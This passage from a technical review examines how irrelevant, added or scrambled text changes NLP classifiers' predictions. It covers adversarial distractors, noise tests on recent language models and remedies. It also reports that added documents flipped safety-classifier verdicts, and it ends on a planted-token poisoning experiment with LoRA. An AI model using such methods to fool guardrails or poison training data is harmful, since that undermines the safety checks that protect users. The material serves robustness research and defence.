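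That explanation fits the first two tests better than the third. Adding words to the premise removes none of the words it shares with the hypothesis, yet average accuracy still fell by almost 18 points. Twenty extra words probably also make the fixed-length summary of the premise less precise. None of the tests had a control with neutral filler of the same length, so the effects of overlap, length and odd phrasing are hard to separate. The result for Nie and Bansal's network is also hard to explain, because it lost 27 points in the first test while its share of false neutrals rose only from 33.2% to 43.2%.

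### Random web addresses in tweets

Jia and Liang wrote their distractors to resemble the question, and Naik and colleagues chose their tautologies after studying a model's errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used random strings that targeted no known weakness. Their method, CheckList, follows the software engineering practice of examining only a program's inputs and outputs. In its invariance tests, the tester makes a change that should not affect the prediction and counts how often it does. The paper's tests used unlabelled tweets to airlines.

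The tests added randomly generated user names or shortened web addresses to tweets, as in "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme. @pi9QDK". The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews, and commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A case counted as a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability changed by more than 0.1, so predictions changed at least as often as the failure rates below indicate.

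| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random user name or web address added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Neutral words replaced by other neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The last two rows give a baseline for harmless changes. Four of the five classifiers failed about as often on the random string as on neutral word replacements, so their failures may reflect general instability more than sensitivity to gibberish. Amazon's service failed twice as often on random strings as on neutral replacements, which suggests a particular weakness to random strings.

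The tweets had no labels, so the test cannot measure how many failures changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. BERT and RoBERTa were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on unmodified film reviews, but no such figures exist for the tweets. The failures still matter in practice because tweets often contain user names and web addresses, and customers would routinely send such tweets to these services.

Ribeiro and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to SQuAD passages, which made a large version of BERT fail in 9.8% of cases. Jia and Liang's randomly chosen distractors had lowered F1 by about 32 points. The measures and models differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how closely Jia and Liang's sentences imitated the question.

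### Retraining on the added text

After retraining their spam filters, Lowd and Meek retested them on padding from the same word lists. Jia and Liang tested retraining more strictly. They generated a raw AddSent sentence for each SQuAD training example, skipping the crowd workers to save money, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. They then tested it on ordinary paragraphs, on AddSent, and on a modified AddSent that puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

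| Test data | F1, trained on original data | F1, trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining closed 87% of the gap on AddSent but only 12% on the modified version. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The modified version changes both the added sentence's position and its fake answer, so the experiment cannot show which shortcut the model relied on more.

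*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes placing the distractor at random positions and using a wider range of fake answers, because more varied training data should make both shortcuts less useful. It also recommends adding input features that mark relations such as antonymy. Without them, a model that has learned to search the whole paragraph may still fail to tell "domestic" from "foreign".

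Naik and colleagues found much the same with tautologies. They retrained two of their models on the original MultiNLI pairs plus a copy of each pair with "and false is not true" added. The BiLSTM's accuracy on pairs with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its clean accuracy of 70.2%. But the retrained model scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red". They don't report its accuracy on this second phrase before retraining, so retraining may have helped slightly, but most of the problem remained.

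Nie and Bansal's network did worse. Its clean accuracy fell from 74.2% to 66.6%, and it reached only 49.3% on text containing the phrase it had trained on. Training on the same noisy data can therefore make one model robust to a phrase but lower another's clean accuracy, so testers also need to measure clean accuracy after retraining.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned retraining into a diagnostic test. They wanted to know whether a model fails on altered text because its training data lacked such text or because it cannot learn to handle it. The procedure is:

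1. Train the model on ordinary data.
2. Measure its accuracy on clean test items and on altered ones. The difference is the gap.
3. Continue training on a small number of altered examples with their correct labels. Liu and colleagues tried different numbers, up to 1,000.
4. Stop when accuracy on a clean development set has not improved for five passes through the altered examples.
5. Measure both accuracies again on items that the model has not trained on.

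If the gap closes and clean accuracy holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the gap remains and clean accuracy holds, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model itself. If clean accuracy falls, the altered data conflict with the original data, for instance because one set has annotation artifacts (accidental patterns left by the people or programs that made it) that the other lacks.

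They applied the procedure to five of Naik and colleagues' tests and to Jia and Liang's distractors, using two networks for each task.

| Altered text | What happened to the gap | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Closed almost completely | Held |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Closed almost completely | Held |
| Five tautologies after the premise | Stayed | Held |
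| Misspelled words | Stayed | Held |
| Questions of arithmetic | Closed completely | Fell |
| Distractor sentences in SQuAD | Closed by about 60% | Fell |

ESIM, an inference network, needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training data, to close more than 90% of the gap on both hypothesis tautologies. A failure that so few examples can mostly fix is unlikely to reflect a deep inability to understand language.

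Liu and colleagues measured the gap with the same tautology the model was trained on. Naik and colleagues' experiment with "green is not red" suggests that a model can pass this check and still fail on other irrelevant phrases. Closing the gap therefore shows only that the model can learn to ignore one phrase, not that it has learned to ignore irrelevant text in general.

The premise tautologies are weak evidence of a fault in the model, at least for ESIM, whose accuracy on them started only 2.5 points below its clean accuracy. ESIM compares the two sentences word by word instead of compressing each one into a summary first, so its small loss supports the idea that extra words hurt Naik and colleagues' models partly by making their summary of the premise less accurate. Where a large gap remains, another possibility is that 1,000 examples were too few.

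The arithmetic test shows why a closed gap can be misleading. In one example, the model must decide whether "less than 750 pounds" follows from a premise about 350 pounds of cement. ESIM closed the gap after 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on whether "more than" and "less than" appear and in which sentence, correctly labeled 82% of the examples. A model that learns those rules will do well on the test but worse on ordinary pairs.

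Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 examples with the SQuAD distractors. This closed more than 60% of the performance gap, but performance on ordinary paragraphs fell by 7%. Jia and Liang had closed more of the gap while losing only 0.7 points. They trained on clean and altered examples together, whereas Liu and colleagues continued training on altered examples alone and reported the learning rate that gave the best score on altered text, which favours robustness over clean accuracy. Some of the loss may therefore come from the training procedure. Mixing clean examples into the fine-tuning data would be a simple way to test this.

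Larger pretrained models can show the same tradeoff. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated a large RoBERTa model that judges whether statements follow from tables by fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model then did better on altered test items but worse on the original ones.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Apart from the tables experiment, all of these results come from models that are at least six years old. Current language models can do the same tasks from a written instruction. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports clean MultiNLI accuracies of 81.5% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 87.8% for a RoBERTa model trained on the task. Published reruns of the tautology tests on current models are hard to find, so the available comparisons are indirect.

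*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that adding harmless reference documents flipped the verdicts of five safe-or-unsafe classifiers in about 11% of cases for user requests and 8% for replies. Two other 2025 papers tested small edits to sentiment texts rather than added text. In *FLUKE*, misspellings changed 4% of BERT's labels and none of GPT-5's, but the uncertainty range for BERT is 1.6% to 9.8%, so the difference is weak evidence of progress. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, GPT-4o failed 8 of 50 CheckList-style robustness tests, which used typing errors.

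In the most detailed recent test, *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words, each made of three to eight random letters, before each question. Two of their four question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple choice, so answering them is a sort of classification, although the meaning of each option changes from question to question.

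They asked each question 20 times without the noise and 20 times with it, using ten different noise strings. Let $s_i$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without noise, and $\bar{s}_i$ the average probability with it. The change is $d_i = \bar{s}_i - s_i$, and instability is its average size over all $N$ questions, ignoring direction:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |d_i|$$

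If noise raises the probability by 10 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half, overall accuracy stays the same but instability is 10%. Since language models vary their answers even when nothing changes, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much instability this variation would produce and subtracted it. They also measured the average loss on the tenth of questions that the noise hurt most. These are their results on MMLU-Pro:

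| Model | Accuracy without noise | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Loss on worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6 |

The largest fall in accuracy was 3.6 points, compared with average falls of 17 to 23 points in the tautology tests, even though the noise was thousands of times longer. This gap may overstate the improvement, because Naik and colleagues chose phrases that disturbed a known cue, while random pseudo-words share almost nothing with the question or its answers. A fairer comparison would test the newer models on distractors like Jia and Liang's.

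The models tested by Naik and colleagues also mostly erred in the same direction, towards neutral, because they relied on the same cue. In the newer test, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question that noise made harder for one model was no more likely than any other to become harder for another model. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the noise would help or hurt. This looks more like noise generally disturbing close decisions between answers than models responding to a shared spurious cue.

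Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words produced some instability in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The loss on the worst tenth of questions stopped growing after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5 but kept growing up to 10,000 for GPT-5.4. The length of the noise also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 had a correlation of only 0.08, so a tester who tries one length could easily miss the questions that fail at another.

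Zhang and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so the table probably overstates the problem for models that reason before answering. When they told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and the loss on its worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable. Raising the level from medium to high did not reduce its worst losses further. At the high level, it made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

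## Sentences reduced to nonsense that keep their labels

A classifier should not keep predicting the same label with high confidence once a text no longer means anything. Feng and colleagues deleted words from texts one at a time, and Gupta and colleagues mostly sorted, shuffled, repeated and replaced words. People could make little sense of the resulting texts, but neural networks still labelled them with high confidence.

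### Deleting the least important words

Feng and colleagues started from a common way of explaining a prediction, which is to delete one word and see how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If $\hat{y}$ is the label predicted for the text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$th word, the importance of that word is

$$g(x_i \mid x) = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x_{-i})$$

If deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, the importance of "not" is 0.50. A word has negative importance if deleting it makes the network more confident.

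People usually use importance scores to highlight the most important words. Feng and colleagues instead repeatedly deleted the least important word, recalculating the scores each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. If the scores measure importance as people assume, the remaining words should be the ones a reader needs.

The exact calculation requires one run of the network for every word, so they used an approximation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, $e_i$, called its embedding. Deleting a word is roughly like setting its embedding to zero, and the probability then falls by about

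$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \frac{\partial p_{\hat{y}}(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

The derivative measures how quickly the probability changes as those numbers change. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every word, and this approximation selected the same words for deletion as the exact calculation. The program also followed several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest possible texts.

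They applied the method to SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. They shortened the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or photograph unchanged.

In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, and Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the network gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. The program then reduced the question to the single word "did", and the network gave the same answer with a higher confidence of 0.91.

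Such short remainders were typical. The average reduced text had 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

In another SQuAD example, the passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program deleted "Broncos" first, because it had the lowest importance of any word in the question. The question no longer specified a team, but the network still answered Stanford. It was just as confident about "Where did practice the Super?" Its confidence fell to about half only when the question was down to "did practice Super?" The network's answer to the full question counts as correct in a measure of clean accuracy, even though the network gave almost no weight to the team's name.

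Because the program stops before the prediction changes, every reduced text keeps its label by design, so 100% agreement is not evidence. The evidence has to come from the networks' confidence and from how people interpret the same texts. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another.

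| Task | Human accuracy, original text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The workers also saw each original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by the program and one made by deleting words at random. They preferred the program's version only about half the time on SQuAD and SNLI, so the words it kept looked almost arbitrary to them.

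The SNLI rows are less clear-cut than the SQuAD row. Workers who can't make sense of a fragment may choose "neutral" by default, which would explain why accuracy on neutral pairs barely fell. Accuracy on contradictions stayed well above the 33% expected from guessing, and some of those fragments may still have contradicted the premise. For example, the single word "sleeping" reasonably contradicts a premise about a man running. But many fragments clearly did not support their labels. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the network labelled the one-word hypothesis "dancing" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.71.

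Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability and never shows it a text for which the probability should be spread evenly across the labels. They considered whether too much training was the cause, but versions of the SQuAD network saved earlier in training gave similar results. The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was ranked the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the program deleted only one minor word.

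Another of their results suggests that the data were partly responsible. They took 150 reduced SNLI texts made with one network and gave them to a network with a different design, which predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. If the fragments had kept their labels only because of a quirk in the first network, the second should have agreed much less often. Both had presumably learned the same associations between single words and labels from SNLI.

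### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

A search for strings that preserve the prediction tends to find the worst cases. Gupta and colleagues applied fixed recipes to whole test sets, so their agreement figures reflect more than the worst cases. They mainly tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on MultiNLI, SNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2. The task in QQP and MRPC is to decide whether two questions or two sentences, respectively, mean the same thing. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

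Their nine "destructive transformations" fall into three families:

- Four keep the words and destroy their order. They sort the words alphabetically, reverse them, shuffle them or, in tasks with two texts, replace one text with a sorted copy of the other. Sorting turns "the film is funny and never dull" into "and dull film funny is never the".
- Four rank the words by importance with gradients, much as Feng and colleagues did, and then drop, repeat, replace or copy words according to their rank.
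- One uses phrase-based machine translation, an older technique that learns from counts which phrases go together. It generates word sequences full of phrases that correlate with a label but make no sense as a whole.

After sorting, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 79.1% of MultiNLI pairs and 83.3% of SST-2 sentences. Guessing would produce more agreement on SST-2, because it has two labels and MultiNLI has three. Adjusted for this, the two results are nearly the same, at about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

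Agreement varied widely between the families of transformations. On MultiNLI, it averaged 82.35% for those that only changed word order, 60.65% for those based on gradients and 57.02% for the translation method. So RoBERTa's predictions depended much more on which words were present than on their order. Its confidence remained high on invalid MultiNLI inputs, averaging 94.63%, when an even spread over three labels would be 33.3%.

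Crowd workers did much worse on the same kind of material. Gupta and colleagues gave them 450 ruined inference pairs, 50 from each transformation, and asked them to reconstruct the text as best they could and then label it. They chose the correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% on the originals. (Their score counts correct labels, while agreement counts matches with the model's own earlier prediction, so the two should not be subtracted from each other.)

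Other networks behaved much like RoBERTa. Across eleven models tested on MultiNLI, average agreement ranged from 67.1% for the standard version of BERT to 75.8% for a version of ESIM. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had slightly higher agreement than the standard ones, so increasing model size did not help. ESIM's result is surprising because its architecture processes words in sequence.

### Why better calibration did not help

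A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

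Gupta and colleagues tried three standard ways to reduce it. Label smoothing trains the model on targets such as 90% for the correct label, with the rest spread over the others. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. Temperature scaling leaves the trained model unchanged and divides all its scores by one constant before the softmax.

| Method | Calibration error on ordinary text | Agreement, changed order | Agreement, gradient-based | Agreement, translation |
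|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 82.35% | 60.65% | 57.02% |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 81.85% | 59.51% | 56.30% |
| Focal loss | 0.05 | 80.39% | 60.32% | 56.49% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 81.49% | 59.18% | 57.04% |

Focal loss more than halved the calibration error, yet agreement fell by at most 2 points. Agreement was the wrong measure for temperature scaling, because scaling never changes the predicted label. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.91, and dividing them by 1.5 lowers it to 0.79 but leaves the same label on top. The small differences in the last row must therefore have another cause, perhaps separate training runs. Comparing confidence on invalid inputs would have been a fairer test.

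Even then the method would probably do little. Feng and colleagues point out that it adjusts confidence over a whole dataset, so it cannot lower confidence only for the particular inputs that warrant it. Calibrating on ordinary text also does not show whether the model's confidence is accurate on kinds of text missing from the calibration set.

### Training only on shuffled sentences

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the models had learned spurious correlations, so they reversed the experiment by training RoBERTa only on shuffled texts with the original labels and testing it on ordinary ones. It reached 84.56% accuracy on MultiNLI, compared with 87.31% after normal training. The losses ranged from 1.3 points on SNLI to 4.7 points on MRPC.

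A model can therefore learn from unordered words most of what it needs to do well on these test sets. But RoBERTa had already been pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text, so it may have learned something about word order there.

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) appears to remove that doubt. It describes networks trained on shuffled sentences even in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict hidden words. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, these networks still achieved high accuracy on many of those tasks. The paper proposes that they succeed almost entirely by using statistics about which words occur together.

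Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that shuffling the pre-training data left more order than was apparent. The shuffling happened before tokenization, so the pieces of a long word stayed next to each other in the right order. In short sentences, many words also kept their original neighbours by chance. A network can learn to use positions from these remnants.

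To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence, using the networks' internal representations of those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for a normally trained network, 71.8% for one trained on shuffled words and 50.2% for one with no information about position.

Shuffled pre-training lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on GLUE, the group of tasks that includes MultiNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2, and by 8.1 points on a set of harder, more context-sensitive tasks. One of the harder tasks uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the reader has to work out who "he" is. The words alone, without their order, aren't enough to tell, since either man could have explained a theory to the other.

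### Whether word order is redundant

These results support the objection that high agreement is not necessarily a fault. If the words of a sentence nearly always determine its meaning, a classifier that ignores their order loses little, and its prediction on a shuffled sentence may be reasonable. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) makes this point about language in general, arguing that if word meanings make word order redundant in, say, over 90% of cases, the success of models trained on scrambled text may be unsurprising.

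Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested the objection directly. They measured how well a scrambled version $t$ identifies the original sentence $s$ with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence $s$, and $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability that a second model, trained to put scrambled words back in order, recovers $s$ from the scrambled words $t$. A value of 10 means that seeing the scrambled words makes the original sentence about 1,000 times as probable. Chen and colleagues trained the reordering model on 600,000 scrambled versions of sentences from Wikipedia. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", because "the rock throws Sam" is implausible, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", because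 "John beats Sam" is just as likely.

They then checked how often RoBERTa kept a correct prediction after scrambling. Across seven tasks, it tended to keep more predictions when the original order was easier to restore. However, the uncertainty range for the overall effect, −0.09 to 3.67, just includes zero, so they overstate the effect by calling it strong. The differences between tasks are more informative. RoBERTa's consistency fell to near chance on RTE, another inference task, when a sentence's order was hard to restore, but stayed high on SST-2 whether or not the order was recoverable.

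Most likely, the label of an SST-2 review rarely depends on word order, because words such as "fascinating" and "dull" largely determine the sentiment. The result does not fit the alternative explanation, that RoBERTa reconstructs the original order. Such words are good though incomplete evidence about a review, as "never dull" shows, and not a spurious cue. So 83.3% agreement on sorted film reviews is weak evidence that a sentiment classifier has learned the wrong thing.

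For natural language inference the case against the models is stronger, although its best-known statistic contributes little. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled each MultiNLI pair in 100 ways, never leaving a word in its original position. For 98.7% of pairs, at least one of the 100 versions led a large RoBERTa model to the correct label. But a program that guessed at random among three labels would do even better on this measure, because its chance of missing 100 times in a row is

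$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$$

A more useful figure from the same experiment is the share of scrambled versions that get the correct label when the original pair did. Random guessing would give 33%, and a model that used only the set of words would give 100%. The share was 70.7% for RoBERTa and 84.2% for InferSent, an older network, so RoBERTa, the more accurate model, was somewhat more sensitive to word order. Sinha and colleagues also found that RoBERTa labelled scrambled sentences correctly more often when each word's new neighbours had the usual grammatical type, such as an adjective next to a noun. It may be using fragments of grammar that survive the scrambling by chance.

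The 35% from Gupta and colleagues' crowd workers does not settle how much a person can recover from such pairs. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled pairs to two experts in the task, who scored 58% and 38%. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but the researchers had picked them for that reason. The higher expert score is well above chance, so scrambled pairs contain some usable evidence, and a tester who treats them all as invalid will overstate the model's fault.

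Readable sentences avoid this difficulty. HANS is a collection of inference pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A pair in that style would be "The teacher behind the twins laughed" and "The twins laughed", where only the structure of the premise shows that it was the teacher who laughed. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, tested a version of BERT trained on MultiNLI on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. It was right on 99.92% of the pairs where the correct answer was entailment, and on 0.58% of the others. BERT predicted entailment almost every time the words matched, the same reliance on word overlap that Naik and colleagues had found with their tautologies. Redundancy does not justify ignoring word order here, because the correct answer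 depended on it.

Similar networks use word order when the task rewards it. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and about 70% of its sentences are. After Al-Negheimish and colleagues cut the sentences into three-word chunks and shuffled the chunks, BERT classified only 19% of them as grammatical, and only 12% with two-word chunks. A few of the shuffled sentences may still have been grammatical. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling reduced the word-level accuracy of two multilingual networks, mBERT and XLM-R, to nearly zero in every language tested. Those networks predict hidden words, and the neighbouring words are the main evidence for that task. Insensitivity to word order therefore seems to come largely from the classification tasks and their training data.

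Recent work on large language models has tested scrambled input in other ways. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) measured how often models could restore scrambled expressions. Of the expressions a model could explain well in their normal order, it restored only 18.4% when no neighbouring parts had stayed together, and 40.2% when two pairs had. Being able to explain an expression therefore did not ensure that a model could recognise it when scrambled, though a full sentence offers more context. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that shuffling the input almost always lowers accuracy, even when only the answer options change places. Neither result shows how often a current model would keep its label, or its confidence, on the sorted sentences that fooled RoBERTa.

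### Training a classifier to recognise nonsense

Whatever the cause of high agreement, a developer may want a classifier that detects when a text makes no sense. To achieve this, Feng and colleagues used the entropy term described in the opening section, which rewards the model for uncertainty on reduced texts. They continued training each network, alternating two batches of ordinary examples with two batches of reduced ones.

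Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 77.41% to 78.03% on SQuAD, from 85.71% to 85.72% on SNLI and from 61.61% to 61.54% on VQA. The program now had to stop deleting words sooner, so reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average. The Tesla question was reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The improvement on SNLI was small, and the average reduced hypothesis still had only 2.20 words. The network labelled "two man dancing" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.72.

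The choice of nonsensical texts for training mattered. When Feng and colleagues trained on texts shortened to the same lengths by deleting words at random, neither accuracy on clean texts nor the length of the reduced texts improved. Random deletions may often leave words on which the network's confidence is already low, so training on them has little to correct.

Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies on RoBERTa. The first rejects any text whose top probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, which they tuned on held-out data. The second adds an entropy term like that of Feng and colleagues during training and then applies a threshold. (Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign before this term in a loss that training minimises, which would make the model more certain about nonsense. The model became less certain, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The third gives the classifier an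 extra label, "invalid", and trains it on ruined texts with that label.

In the table, the number before each slash is clean accuracy and the number after it is the share of invalid inputs that the method caught, both in percent.

| Collection | Normal training | Threshold only | Entropy term and threshold | Extra "invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
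| SNLI | 90.70 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 94.04 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

The plain threshold did badly because RoBERTa was almost as confident on nonsense as on real text. A threshold high enough to catch more of the nonsense would also have rejected many valid texts. The extra label caught the most invalid inputs on every collection.

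Gupta and colleagues claim in their abstract that models trained to recognise invalid inputs can be robust without a drop in performance. Their table only partly supports this. With the extra label, clean accuracy on SNLI was practically unchanged. The losses on MRPC and SST-2 were 3 pairs out of 408 and 11 sentences out of 872, which could easily be chance. But the 1.87 points lost on MultiNLI are about 184 of 9,815 pairs, too many to dismiss as chance. QQP shows the largest loss, almost 4 points, but its figure for normal training matches the one for SST-2 to the second decimal, so one of them may be a copying error. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the entropy term sometimes reduced clean accuracy by more than 1%.

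Entropy training worked better for Sinha and colleagues on MultiNLI. They trained a large RoBERTa model to be uncertain about one scrambled copy of each training pair, and its clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. They used only one kind of nonsense and no threshold, which may be why accuracy did not fall. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. This is close to the natural floor of about 33%, although Sinha and colleagues saw room for improvement because the figure was still far from zero. A model that gives every scrambled pair the same default label will be correct on about a third of a balanced test set, while one that guesses anew for each scrambled version would score nearly 100%.

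Al-Negheimish and colleagues developed the extra label further by adding one invalid example for every valid training example. They made the invalid examples by shuffling single words, two-word chunks or three-word chunks. After training on MultiNLI, BERT flagged 94.5% to 99.5% of shuffled pairs as invalid and wrongly flagged 1.36% of valid pairs. Pairs shuffled in three-word chunks were the hardest to detect because they keep the most structure.

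When nonsense is rare, even this low error rate can make the classifier reject more good texts than nonsensical ones. If 100 out of 10,000 texts are nonsense, it catches about 97 of them and rejects about 135 good ones.

Training on shuffled text also improved BERT's reading of intact sentences. On the HANS pairs where matching words wrongly suggest entailment, its accuracy rose from 0.58% to 38.14%. This was still worse than guessing between the two possible answers, but BERT no longer treated matching words as proof of entailment. However, its accuracy fell on some pairs with the same kind of word overlap where entailment was correct.

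The ability to reject nonsense did not transfer to a new task. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first trained BERT to tell shuffled Wikipedia sentences from intact ones, then used it in a question-answering system with no "invalid" option. The system answered shuffled questions just as it had before. When models had that option, rejection carried over well to new data. The model trained on MultiNLI flagged at least 93.9% of shuffled pairs from ANLI, a harder inference dataset it had never seen.

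In both experiments with an extra label, however, the same methods produced the nonsense for training and testing. Gupta and colleagues also trained on one transformation at a time and tested on the other eight, and report that the protection can carry over. This is more encouraging than the result for digit classifiers, which learned to reject random static but then failed on slightly optimised static. But all nine transformations use real words, so a model that has learned to detect disordered English may not recognise random characters or strings that an attacker finds by search.

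## Tokens that decide the label: planted cues and trigger words

An irrelevant token may change a classifier's prediction because the classifier has learned to use it as a spurious cue. Researchers can create such a cue deliberately by planting a token in the training texts of one class. After training the classifier, they add the same token to test texts of every class. If predictions shift toward the class that had the token in training, the planted association is the likely cause.

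### One date in the training texts

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, ran this experiment on models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a network's weights, which is expensive for a large model. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, then $B$ has 1,000 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 1,000 columns, where $r$ is the rank. Full fine-tuning would adjust all one million numbers in $W$, while LoRA adjusts only the numbers in $B$ and $A$, which total 2,000 at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

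Mateos Salles and colleagues planted country names, HTML tags and dates such as "2014-09-25" in training texts of one class only. They varied the share of that class they altered, the number of items per text, the items' position and the rank. In the most extreme test, they put one date into every training text of one class and trained at rank 64, then put a date into every test text, whatever its class.

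| Model | Texts labelled class 0 | Texts labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

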